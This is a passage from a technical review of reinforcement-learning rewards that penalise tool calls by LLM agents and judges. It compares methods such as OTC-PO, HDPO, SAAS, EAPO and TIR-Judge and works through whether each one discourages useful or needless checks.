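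*CARE-PO* objects that the minimum drifts during training because it comes from the model's own samples. Training a judge makes this worse, because a judge can guess the right answer without the tool. If four rollouts in the word-count case skip the tool, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right, which sets k to 0. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest k found across passes through the data, so one lucky guess can keep k at 0 for the rest of training. OTC-PO then multiplies the reward for a rollout with one call by 0.87. Using the tool to count words still earns a higher expected reward than skipping it, because 0.87 × 0.96 is well above 0.60, but searching for the obscure claim does not, because 0.87 × 0.76 is below 0.70.

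Wang and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions with search and agents that solve math problems with code. They used GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare rollouts within a group. Their PPO version therefore has no group minimum, so it always uses the cosine formula. The baselines are Search-R1 for search and ToRL for code, neither of which penalizes tool calls. They measured search accuracy as the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

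| Agent and algorithm | Benchmark | Accuracy, baseline → OTC-PO | Calls, baseline → OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B, PPO | NQ | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| Search, 3B, PPO | HotpotQA | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| Search, 3B, GRPO | NQ | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 |
| Search, 3B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| Search, 7B, PPO | NQ | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
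| Search, 7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| Search, 7B, GRPO | NQ | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 |
| Search, 7B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |
| Code, 1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.2 → 1.1 |
| Code, 1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.3 → 1.1 |
| Code, 7B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7% → 36.7% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| Code, 7B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 2.1 → 0.8 |

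The largest cut in tool calls was 68.3%, for the 7-billion-parameter search agent on NQ, a set of real search queries. Its accuracy there fell by only 0.3 points. The same agent trained with PPO also beat its baseline on all five question sets outside its training data. The smaller PPO agent lost accuracy on both benchmarks in the table and on four of those five sets, possibly because it needed some of the searches it stopped making.

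The GRPO search agents gained accuracy, but not necessarily because they searched less. Wang and colleagues note that GRPO was less stable than PPO and that their reward delayed GRPO's early collapse, so the baseline may have suffered more from instability. They also changed the search prompt to ask the model to make every search count. They left the code prompt unchanged, and code calls still fell by half or more.

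On the AIME competitions, each drop in accuracy amounts to one problem out of 30. *AdaTIR* (2026), a rival method for math agents, cites a 14.2% drop in accuracy under OTC-PO. This matches the relative drop from 23.3% to 20.0%, which is also one problem. These results are too noisy to show whether charging for calls made models skip checks in math.

Average accuracy can also stay stable when an agent skips useful searches. On NQ, the larger PPO agent gave the same answer as its baseline with fewer calls on 86.2% of questions. It was right where the baseline was wrong on 6.45%, and wrong where the baseline was right on 6.92%. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between two training runs, but some may come from the agent skipping searches it should have made.

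### Keeping accuracy and efficiency apart

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward cannot handle both accuracy and reducing tool calls well. If the charge is large, the agent gives up useful calls. If it is small, differences in accuracy dominate the standard deviation and the charge hardly affects the advantages. This second problem applies to groups with both right and wrong answers. When every answer in a group is right, GRPO magnifies a small charge.

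Their method, HDPO, computes two advantages. The accuracy advantage compares each rollout with the whole group, using a reward that is 90% correctness and 10% format. The efficiency advantage uses a second reward:

efficiency reward = 1 / (n + 1) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

A right answer gets an efficiency reward of 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one call and 0.33 with two. HDPO compares this reward only with those of the other right rollouts. Including the wrong rollouts, which get zero, would lower the mean and give even right answers with wasteful calls a positive advantage. Wrong rollouts get an efficiency advantage of zero. If fewer than two answers in a group are right, the whole group gets zero. Training adds the accuracy loss, with a weight of 1, to the efficiency loss, with a weight of 0.15.

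In the earlier group of four right rollouts with 0, 0, 1 and 1 calls, the accuracy advantages are all zero. The efficiency advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which weighting reduces to +0.15, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. In the group with two right and two wrong answers, the right answer without a call gets 1.15 in total, the right answer with a call gets 0.85, and both wrong answers get −1. A call now lowers a right answer's total by 0.30 in both groups, whereas the fixed charge of 0.01 lowered its advantage by 2 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

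The design also delays the pressure to make fewer calls. While most answers are wrong, few groups have two correct rollouts to compare, so the agent mainly learns to answer correctly. This reduces the risk that it abandons tools before it learns to use them.

HDPO still does not account for what a call is worth. For the same groups of four, the average weighted advantage of rollouts with a call minus that of rollouts without is +0.58 for the word count, −0.07 for the obscure claim and −0.21 for the chat reply. The judge would keep calling a tool to count words and stop calling tools in chat, but it would also skip a search that gains 0.06 on the obscure claim. The weight of 0.15 produces this result regardless of the resources the search uses.

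Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an agent that answers questions about images with Python, text search and image search. It started from Qwen3-VL-8B, imitated filtered examples, and then trained on about 5,000 prompts with 16 rollouts each. They report a call rate of 2%, against 98% for standard GRPO. Accuracy in percent, on the same base model and training data, was:

| Training | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
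|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

Accuracy fell on every benchmark when the weight rose from 0.15 to 0.20. Yan and colleagues think the agent had begun to skip useful calls. The agent still beat standard GRPO on four of the five benchmarks, so most of the calls it skipped probably had little value. The comparison does not include a single combined reward with a well-chosen penalty for calls, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from separating the advantages.

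It is also unclear how much tools contributed to Metis's accuracy. Yan and colleagues credit Python for a 26.4-point gain over the base model on WeMath, a math benchmark. If the call rate there was close to 2%, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better reasoning without tools.

The setup favored few calls in other ways too. Before imitation training, Yan and colleagues removed examples that the base model could reliably solve without tools. They also prompted the agent to minimize unnecessary tool use and not to call a tool to confirm what it already knows. That prompt alone might lead a judge trained with it to skip checks.

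### A claim verifier with a charge

The trained model most similar to a judge is the verifier in *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026). It reads a scientific claim with figures or tables from a paper and decides whether they support or refute the claim. Like a judge, it gives a verdict after optional tool calls, but it doesn't score another model's responses. It can make up to five calls, using tools that return a row or column of a table, turn a chart into text, or enlarge part of an image.

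The reward uses OTC-PO's coefficient, written here as s:

reward = s × (correctness + 0.1 × format) − 0.1 × (length penalty + error penalty)

The minimum k comes only from the current group, so a lucky guess does not affect later groups. If every verdict in the group is wrong, s is 1 for all of them, so the coefficient does not discourage calls on the hardest claims. If every right verdict used a tool, a wrong verdict without a call has s = 0 and loses its format reward of up to 0.1. A wrong verdict with calls keeps some of that reward, which gives the verifier a small incentive to call tools on such claims.

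Guesses still distort k within a group. If four rollouts make no call and guess at random, at least one is right 94% of the time. When that happens, a right verdict that used one call gets only 0.90 of the full reward, so a check that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% would not increase the expected reward.

Zhou and colleagues trained the verifier with and without the coefficient, starting from Qwen3.5-4B. They tested both versions with a prompt that encouraged tool use:

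| Training | SciVer accuracy | MuSciClaims accuracy | Calls per claim | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 76.96% | 73.47% | 1.05 | 2,760 |
| With the coefficient | 81.20% | 78.61% | 0.74 | 1,362 |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points while calls fell by 30%, so the charge did not harm this verifier on average, though the verifier may still have skipped checks on some claims. Responses also became half as long, which may explain part of the gain. Training allowed at most 4,096 tokens, so without the coefficient, some responses may have run out of room before reaching a verdict.

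Another result makes the benefit of the coefficient less certain. Zhou and colleagues trained the same base model on the same claims with the tools and reward of VTool-R1, an earlier method with no efficiency reward. The resulting model also reached 81.20% on SciVer, and 76.83% on MuSciClaims. High accuracy did not depend on an efficiency reward, although the two methods' rewards can't be compared directly because their tools also differ.

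Training improved the verifier's reasoning from evidence as well as its tool calls. In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave the trained verifier and its base model a written statement of the relevant visual evidence, with no images or tools. The trained verifier judged 71.67% of claims correctly, compared with 60.33% for the base model. Better reasoning raises p0 when the prompt already contains the relevant evidence. As p0 rises, some calls that were worthwhile early in training become unnecessary, which may partly explain a reduction in calls.

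A separate error penalty applies to calls that fail. The first call that fails to run adds 0.30 to the penalty and each later one adds 0.15, with similar amounts for badly formatted calls. The penalty is then multiplied by a weight of 0.1, so the first failure lowers the reward by 0.03. Zhou and colleagues found that these graded penalties made training smoother than a coarser penalty for tool errors. They compared training curves rather than final accuracy, so it is unclear whether the smoother training also produced better verdicts.

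## Charging only for calls that were not needed

A model trained with a charge on every call can still make too many needless calls while also skipping too many necessary ones. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) analyzed MMSearch-R1 on 2,000 questions. The agent, which was trained with a flat discount on searched answers, failed to search when it needed to in over 10% of cases and searched unnecessarily in over 30%. A larger discount would reduce the needless searches but increase the skipped ones.

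Some newer rewards therefore penalize a call only if the model could probably have done without it. Yang and colleagues use another language model to decide whether each call was necessary. The methods below instead estimate p0 by running the model on the same prompt without the tool and counting how often it is right. If p0 is high, a call can improve accuracy only a little. A low p0 does not prove that a call would help, since the model may also fail with the tool. The researchers tested all these methods on question-answering agents, not on judges.

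### How SAAS sets the charge

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. For each question, the method goes through these steps:

1. Sample four rollouts with search disabled and four with search available.
2. Count the right answers in each set and use the counts to classify the question.
3. Score each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words match the reference.
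4. If the answer matches fully, subtract the charge for that class of question.

| Class | Right answers without search | Charge on a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2 or more of 4 | 0.05 for every search |
| Need search | 0 of 4, but at least 1 with search available | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest in any right rollout |
| Undetermined | Any other result | None |

The correctness condition prevents an agent from gaining by skipping a search and answering wrongly. A rollout can include at most five searches, so a right answer always keeps at least 0.75 of its reward.

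SAAS computes advantages separately within each set of four rollouts, so a rollout with search disabled is never compared with one that searched. The penalty for searching affects the advantages only when the search-enabled rollouts differ in how many searches they made.

Training starts with an outcome-only reward and adds the charge once accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. When Tang and colleagues applied the charge from the start, a 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 40.9%. The full method compares with outcome-only GRPO as follows, averaged over seven sets of questions:

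| Base model | Accuracy, outcome-only → SAAS | Searches per question, outcome-only → SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 |

The 7-billion-parameter agent lost more accuracy than average on questions that require facts from several articles. On three sets of such questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, it lost between 2.7 and 4.0 points while its searches fell by about two thirds. On TriviaQA, its searches fell by three quarters and its accuracy did not change. It probably skipped some searches it needed on the multi-step questions, although the Qwen3-4B agent gained 3.1 points on one of those sets. The 7-billion-parameter agent also still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from memory, down from 100% under the outcome-only reward.

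### Other ways to estimate need

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, keep a record k of the fewest searches in any right answer to a question so far, as OTC-PO does. In a rollout with n searches, a right answer earns

reward = 0.5 × answer score + 0.5 × exp(−0.75 × max(0, n − k))

A perfect answer gets 1 if its number of searches matches the record, 0.74 with one extra search and 0.61 with two. A wrong answer gets nothing from the second term. The full system also adds written advice from past rollouts and a worked example to the training prompts. With these aids, the second term cut searches on HotpotQA from 2.06 to 1.62 per question, and the answer score fell from 54.5 to 54.1. Without them, it cut searches from 2.16 to 1.03, and the score fell from 51.3 to 49.3. Lan and colleagues think an agent without the written advice becomes too cautious and fails to look up essential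 information.

LightSearcher does not force any rollout to go without search, so its record reaches zero only if the agent happens to skip the search and still answers correctly. EAPO, the method in *Learning When Not to Act*, guarantees such attempts. At least two of the 16 rollouts for each prompt run with tools forbidden and disabled. EAPO also reduces the charge on difficult prompts. If d is the share of the 16 rollouts that are wrong and k is the fewest calls in any right one, a rollout with n calls keeps this share of its reward:

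d + (1 − d) × exp(−(n − k))

One call above the minimum reduces the reward to 84% of its full value when a quarter of the rollouts are right, 68% when half are right and 37% when all are. With this term, a 7-billion-parameter agent made 1.99 calls per question on HotpotQA instead of 3.49, and its answer score was 54.1 instead of 51.2. The term barely changed the number of calls on MATH, a set of competition problems. The agent still made about one call per problem, although its base model solved 82% of the problems without tools.

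EAPO measures difficulty over all 16 rollouts, including those that used a tool. If a tool works well, most rollouts succeed, so the prompt looks easy and the penalty for using the tool rises. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes a related problem with using group accuracy to measure difficulty, which is that low accuracy does not distinguish questions that tools can solve from questions beyond both the model and its tools.

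Sathish and colleagues use the simplest estimate of whether a search was needed. Before training, the model tries each question once without tools. If it answers correctly, they label the question search-free throughout training. If the model later searches on a search-free question and answers correctly, it gets only a tenth of the usual reward. Searches on other questions don't reduce the reward.

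Compared with a retrained MMSearch-R1, this change raised accuracy from 56.4% to 59.9% on FVQA-test and from 55.1% to 57.0% on InfoSeek, two sets of questions about images. The search rate stayed at 80.3% on FVQA-test and rose from 59.7% to 85.8% on InfoSeek, perhaps because the agent was no longer penalized for searches it needed. Sathish and colleagues also switched to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

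### Four kinds of reward on the same agent

*ProMMSearchAgent* contains the most direct comparison, with every version trained on the same 6,549 questions about news images. Much as in MMSearch-R1, a question was "tool-free" if the untrained base model got any of eight attempts right without tools, and otherwise "tool-required". About 34% were tool-free. The main version then used this reward:

reward = 0.7 × correctness + 0.2 × decision + 0.1 × format

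The decision score is 1 if the agent calls a tool on a tool-required question or answers a tool-free one directly, and 0 otherwise. It has no correctness condition, so a wrong answer can still earn it. The other versions used a flat 10% discount on the correctness reward after any call, no tool term at all, or a decision score of 1 for any call. A further version raised the weight on the aligned decision score to 0.3 and lowered the weight on correctness to 0.6. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of questions with at least one call, both in percent:

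| Reward | FVQA-test | InfoSeek | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | MMSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.2 / 84.4 | 28.3 / 86.1 | 35.8 / 80.5 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 21.1 / 86.2 | 26.0 / 81.7 |
| Flat discount | 56.9 / 83.4 | 49.7 / 83.2 | 54.7 / 63.4 | 29.1 / 88.4 | 48.2 / 91.2 | 47.7 / 81.9 |
| Outcome-only | 61.6 / 99.9 | 52.1 / 100 | 58.5 / 99.0 | 32.3 / 100 | 58.5 / 100 | 52.6 / 99.8 |
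| Bonus for any call | 58.8 / 99.8 | 50.3 / 100 | 56.7 / 98.0 | 31.2 / 100 | 46.8 / 100 | 48.8 / 99.6 |
| Aligned decision, weight 0.2 | 62.4 / 88.1 | 55.3 / 90.3 | 58.6 / 74.7 | 32.5 / 94.0 | 55.2 / 96.7 | 52.8 / 88.8 |
| Aligned decision, weight 0.3 | 57.6 / 88.2 | 51.3 / 94.8 | 55.1 / 71.4 | 30.3 / 95.0 | 53.0 / 96.3 | 49.5 / 89.1 |

The main benefit of the aligned reward over the outcome-only reward was fewer tool calls. The agent trained with the aligned reward matched the outcome-only agent on average accuracy, and the share of questions on which it called tools was 11 points lower. This reduction was largest on SimpleVQA. On MMSearch, the outcome-only agent did better by 3.3 points.

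The flat discount's low accuracy may be partly due to its agent being "tool-shy", but the agent trained with a bonus for any call had almost the same accuracy and made a call on nearly every question. Raising the decision weight to 0.3 also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average and hardly changed the call rate. Some of these differences must come from something other than the amount of searching, such as the weight on correctness or the quality of the queries.

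The labels were imperfect. People and GPT-4o checked 200 of the questions labeled as requiring a tool and found that 78.5% needed outside knowledge. On the rest, the model had mostly known the relevant facts but reasoned badly.

### Why guessing misleads these estimates

A judge picking the better of two responses may be right without the tool by guessing. If it guesses independently each time, the chance that all k attempts are right is 1/2ᵏ, or 1 in 16 for four attempts and 1 in 256 for eight. A rule that penalized calls only when every attempt without the tool was right would rarely penalize them because of lucky guesses, but the rules above are much looser.

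SAAS classes a prompt as "no search" if at least two of four answers are right, which a guessing judge achieves 11 times in 16. It classes a prompt as "need search" only if all four are wrong, which happens to a guessing judge once in 16. *ProMMSearchAgent*'s rule, like MMSearch-R1's, would label nearly all such prompts tool-free. EAPO's minimum falls to zero if either of its two forced attempts is right, which happens three times in four. A single lucky guess permanently sets LightSearcher's record to zero, and can do the same to OTC-PO's minimum.

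The harm a wrong label does depends on the size of the charge. For each reward and each of the three invented cases, the next table shows the average reward with one call minus the average without, as a fraction of the reward for a right verdict. It assumes many similar prompts, so the judge cannot tell which ones got their label through a lucky guess. For EAPO, two rollouts make no call and 14 make one. For LightSearcher, the record has already fallen to zero.

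| Method | Chance that a guess counts as "tool not needed" | Word-count constraint | Obscure factual claim | Chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 69% | +0.32 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| LightSearcher | Approaches 100% | +0.11 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| EAPO | 75% | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Sathish and colleagues | 50% | −0.16 | −0.42 | −0.51 |
| *ProMMSearchAgent* | 99.6% | +0.07 | −0.23 | −0.29 |

Sathish and colleagues' method mislabels a guessing judge least often but would do the most harm. In the word-count case, the single attempt without code is right 60% of the time, and on those prompts a correct answer that used code earns only a tenth of the reward. Counting with code therefore earns an average of 0.44 (0.96 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4)), while skipping the count earns 0.60. EAPO also discourages counting, mainly because the code works so well that the prompts look easy.

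SAAS mislabels more prompts, but its charge of 0.05 is small enough that the average reward still favors the two useful checks. GRPO can undo this by magnifying small charges. If two of the four search-enabled rollouts make a call, their average advantage is 0.19 higher than that of the other two in the word-count case, but 0.43 lower for the obscure claim. The judge would therefore learn to skip the search for that claim, as it would with a small flat charge.

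More attempts do not always help, because a judge's errors may not be independent. A judge that always picks the longer response will make the same choice in all eight attempts, and if that response happens to be better, a search will seem unnecessary. Swapping the order of the responses would reveal a bias toward the first one, but not a bias toward length. Asking the judge to pick the best of five responses would reduce lucky guesses: under SAAS's rule, random picks would count as "no search" 18% of the time instead of 69%.

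A stricter rule could require the judge to be right in at least seven of eight attempts. A judge that guesses would pass only 3.5% of the time, and one with p0 = 0.9 would pass 81% of the time. But in the chat case, where p0 is 0.75 and the tool adds nothing, the judge would pass only 37% of the time, so most needless calls there would go uncharged. No threshold on p0 alone can fix this, because whether a call is needless depends on p1 − p0.

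### Comparing attempts with and without the tool

In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate that difference for agents that answer factual questions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to answer without search and another to always search, ran each once on every question, and compared the results after subtracting a penalty for searching. The copy that searched scored higher more often on TriviaQA, but the copy without search did so on the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultiHop, so a question's difficulty was a poor guide to whether it needed a search. If both copies failed, Zou and colleagues treated the question as ambiguous and did not count it as evidence against searching.

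The reinforcement learning stage forces some rollouts to begin with a search and prevents others from searching at the first step. Each rollout's advantage has two parts. The first compares the rollout with others of its own kind, as in SAAS. The second is proportional to the difference in average reward between the two kinds and favors the kind with the higher average.

This approach should suit a judge better than a threshold would. Lucky and unlucky guesses still distort the comparison on individual prompts, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel over many prompts. With a rule such as "any attempt right", luck can only make the tool look less necessary.

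The comparison needs many attempts if the gain is small. In the word-count case, the judge needs about nine attempts with code and nine without for the estimated gain to be twice its standard error. For the obscure claim, where a search gains 0.06, it needs about 436 attempts with a search and 436 without. No developer would run that many on one prompt, so the judge has to learn the value of such checks from many similar prompts during training.

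### The cost of extra attempts and of old labels

Attempts without a tool involve no search fees and no tool output to read, but they still take computing time. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, labeling took about 52,000 attempts, half as many as the roughly 105,000 training rollouts. SAAS needs no separate labeling run because it also trains on its search-disabled rollouts, but this leaves only four of the eight rollouts per question for practicing search.

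In return, SAAS can update its labels throughout training. In one run, the share of questions the agent could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When Tang and colleagues instead used fixed labels from the base model, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%, while the number of searches per question hardly changed (1.13 and 1.07). The fixed labels seem to have led the agent to search on the wrong questions rather than too often.

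A judge's labels could go out of date even faster, because training changes p1 as well as p0. The judge that Xu and colleagues trained used code well on checkable instructions only after reinforcement learning. A comparison made before training would have marked those calls as harmful and discouraged the judge from learning to make them.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless fix their labels before reinforcement learning starts, because an estimate made during training changes along with the model. They run 16 attempts without tools and, if no more than half are right, another eight with tools available. Their agent first learns to imitate successful tool use, so the labels at least describe a model that can already use its tools. A judge that guesses would still get more than half of the 16 attempts right 40% of the time, and the method would then never test whether a tool helps.

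The model's internal activations might provide an estimate with less compute. These are the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a linear classifier that uses them to predict, before the model writes anything, whether a task needs a tool. Given one task that needs a tool and one that does not, the classifier scores the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The tasks had controlled difficulty levels with a clear boundary between the two kinds, so a borderline case like the obscure claim would be harder. Training changes the activations, so a developer would have to refit the classifier as the judge improves.

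## Caps, minimums and no-tool rules

Estimating whether a prompt needs a tool takes extra attempts, and lucky guesses can skew the estimate. Some developers avoid this by setting fixed rules in advance. A cap withholds reward from rollouts with too many calls, a minimum withholds it from rollouts with too few, and a no-tool rule penalizes every call on a whole category of prompts. These rules take little compute to apply, but they ignore p1 − p0, so each gives the wrong incentive on some prompts.

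### TIR-Judge's cap

TIR-Judge combines a cap with a no-tool rule. Xu and colleagues give each rollout the reward

R = Rc × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

Rc is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. V is 1 if the rollout meets every condition below, and 0 if it breaks any of them:

- All the code ran without errors.
- The judge made at most three calls.
- The verdict and the code follow the required format.
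- If the prompt concerns safety or general helpfulness, the judge made no calls.

A right verdict therefore earns either 1 or 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

On most prompts, a judge that reaches the right answer gets the same reward whether it makes no calls or up to three, as long as the programs run properly. Up to that cap, the reward works much like an outcome-only reward and does not discourage needless calls that run properly, such as a program that only prints the word "checked".

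A fourth call cuts the reward for a right verdict to 0.1, so the judge would earn only that much even if the call guaranteed a right verdict. If it instead stopped at three calls and guessed between two responses, it would earn 0.5 on average. When TIR-Judge picks the best response from a list in training, it chooses among four to six, so a random pick still earns at least about 0.17 on average. A fourth call can therefore never raise the expected reward, even in the hardest cases.

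The remaining 0.1 matters mostly early in training. If every rollout in a group breaks a rule, correct verdicts get 0.1 and wrong ones get 0. GRPO rescales these to the same advantages as 1 and 0, so the judge still learns which verdicts were correct.

### How failed code deters checks

Let e be the chance that a rollout with calls contains at least one code error. Suppose an error leaves the accuracy at p1, because the judge reads the error message and fixes the program. The average reward with calls is then p1 × (1 − 0.9e), and skipping the tool pays better once

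e > (1 − p0/p1) / 0.9

The threshold is about 42% in the word-count case. It would be 40% if errors instead left the judge no more accurate than it was without code. For the obscure claim, the threshold is only about 9%, assuming a search could fail in the same way.

The next table shows the average reward with one call minus the average reward without it:

| Illustrative case | No errors | Errors in 10% of attempts | Under the no-tool rule |
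|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count constraint | +0.36 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| Obscure factual claim | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.62 |
| Chat reply | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.68 |

A moderate error rate discourages needless tool calls in chat, but only because the calls might fail. It also makes searching for the obscure claim slightly less rewarding than not searching.

Xu and colleagues found syntax or formatting errors in about 6% of the untrained Qwen3 judge's code, far below the 42% at which it would stop using code to count words. But if each program fails 6% of the time, 17% of rollouts with three programs contain a failure, which is enough to deter the judge from running a check with a small gain. Reinforcement learning reduced the error rate to about 1.4%, so errors should deter the judge less as it improves.

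The rule also gives the judge little reason to debug. TIR-Judge receives the last line of each error message, so it can correct its program. But after one program fails, a correct verdict earns at most 0.1, so the incentive to keep checking is a tenth of its usual size. The cap also stops affecting the reward at that point, because the judge has already lost the other 0.9.

### Forbidding tools for a whole category

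The no-tool rule covers 4,000 helpfulness prompts and 1,000 safety prompts, or 19% of TIR-Judge's training data. Xu and colleagues introduced it to discourage tool calls where text reasoning should be enough.

GRPO makes the rule harsher than it looks. Suppose that six of eight rollouts on a chat prompt reach the right verdict, and that three of those six ran code. The advantages are:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
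|---|---|---|
| Right, no call | 1 | +1.29 |
| Right, with a call | 0.1 | −0.68 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 |

Training discourages a correct verdict with a tool call nearly as strongly as a wrong verdict. It also penalizes any sound reasoning in the rollout that made the call.

The rule depends on the prompt's category, which is only a rough guide to whether a check would help. For example, a request for a birthday message of exactly 50 words might well be classed as general helpfulness. With the accuracies of the word-count case, counting with code would then earn 0.096 on average and guessing would earn 0.60, so the judge would learn to guess and lose 36 points of accuracy.

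TIR-Judge's instructions may reduce how often the penalty applies. One set tells the judge that it may use Python and suggests counting words or running test cases. Another asks it to judge harmlessness as well as correctness, tells it to reason in text and does not mention code. If the second set accompanies the no-tool prompts, as seems likely, the judge may rarely try a call there. The developer who picks the instructions would then largely decide when the judge checks. The judge may also learn to treat the instructions as a cue, as the question-answering agents in *Spurious Tool Use* did with irrelevant labels.

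### What TIR-Judge's results show

Giving an untrained judge a code interpreter helped little or lowered accuracy, while training made a large difference. The table shows accuracy on PPE Correctness, averaged over five sets of prompts that cover knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and checkable instructions. The trained judges are TIR-Judge-Zero, the version that learned without examples from a stronger model.

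| Base model and task | Untrained, text only | Untrained, with code | Trained, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, scoring single responses | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, scoring single responses | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, choosing between two | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, choosing between two | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

Some of this gain comes from learning to judge better in general. The tool also contributed, since text-only judges that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data were consistently less accurate on reasoning and instruction following. The text-only judges were slightly more accurate on chat and safety, which suggests that the no-tool rule did not fully protect accuracy in those categories.

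The trained 8-billion-parameter judge scored about the same on chat as the untrained text judge. When choosing between two responses on RewardBench, it scored 94.7% versus the untrained judge's 94.1% on ordinary chat, and 77.4% versus 79.0% on harder chat. It did better on safety, with 88.8% versus 85.8%.

Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning prompts did poorly on other kinds of prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of prompts that call for tools. This explanation fits the chat-only judge. If the no-tool rule applied, that judge would have lost most of its reward for any tool call, so it could not have practiced writing checks. The explanation is less convincing for the reasoning-only judge, which had many chances to run code.

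Xu and colleagues varied the data, the access to code and the number of training rounds, but did not train a version without the cap, the error rule or the no-tool rule. Their results therefore cannot show whether any of these rules reduced needless calls or made the model skip checks.

### A filter that favors fewer calls

TIR-Judge-Zero's training also discourages tool calls through a step separate from the reward. After a round of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues sample four rollouts per prompt and discard those with a wrong verdict, a format error or failed code. They keep one of the remaining rollouts for each prompt, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest calls. They then train the original model to imitate these examples and repeat the reinforcement learning.

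This filter is risky when the judge can guess the right answer. Suppose half of the judge's rollouts in the word-count case use code. In 76% of groups of four, at least one rollout skips the code and is still right, and the filter would keep it because it has the fewest calls. About three quarters of the examples would then show the judge skipping a very useful check. Even if 90% of its rollouts used code, 22% of the examples would show the judge skipping it.

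The next round of reinforcement learning can undo some of this, because rollouts with code still reach the right verdict more often. Accuracy rose over successive rounds, so the filter did no obvious overall harm. Xu and colleagues credit the filter with making TIR-Judge faster than the text-only judges they compared it with, even though running code takes time. They did not test whether the filter also removed useful checks.

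### Softer caps

A cap can be more gradual than TIR-Judge's. Mao and colleagues let their visual question-answering agent make six calls without penalty, then subtract 0.05 from the reward for each further call. A seventh call increases the expected reward if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, so the agent can still make more than six calls on a hard question.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026), on agents that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, ties the limit to the task. If n is the number of calls, B the budget and α the strength of the penalty, the agent loses

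α × max(0, n − B) / B

The penalty for going two calls over budget is 0.5α when the budget is four and 0.2α when it is ten. The budget depends on the number of calls in a reference solution, with some slack, because requiring an exact match would penalize legitimate exploration on complex tasks. Judges rarely have such a reference because their training data usually records the right verdict but not the checks needed to reach it.

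The same reward has its own no-tool rule. When the reference solution contains no calls, the agent earns 1 for making none and 0 for making any. TIR-Judge's rule is safer in one respect, because a judge that makes no calls still has to reach the right verdict.

### A fact checker with a minimum

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check claims using the open web. Like the verifier in *ToolSciVer*, it judges a claim instead of comparing responses. Its verdict is "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". The model, built on Qwen3-8B, can search the web or visit a page, up to 30 times per claim.

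The reward is 1 for a right verdict, plus 0.05 for correct formatting, plus an efficiency bonus of up to 0.15. A rollout with three calls or fewer gets no bonus. This minimum is meant to stop the model from earning the bonus by giving a verdict too early.

For longer rollouts, the bonus depends on the best correct one, an idea that goes back to OTC-PO. Let m be the fewest calls in any correct rollout of the group that made more than three. A rollout with n calls gets this share of the bonus:

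min(1, 2^(−⌊(n − m)/2⌋))

The half-brackets mean rounding down, so the bonus halves with every two calls above m. If m is five, and the format is correct, the total rewards are:

| Calls | Bonus | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | – | 0.20 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
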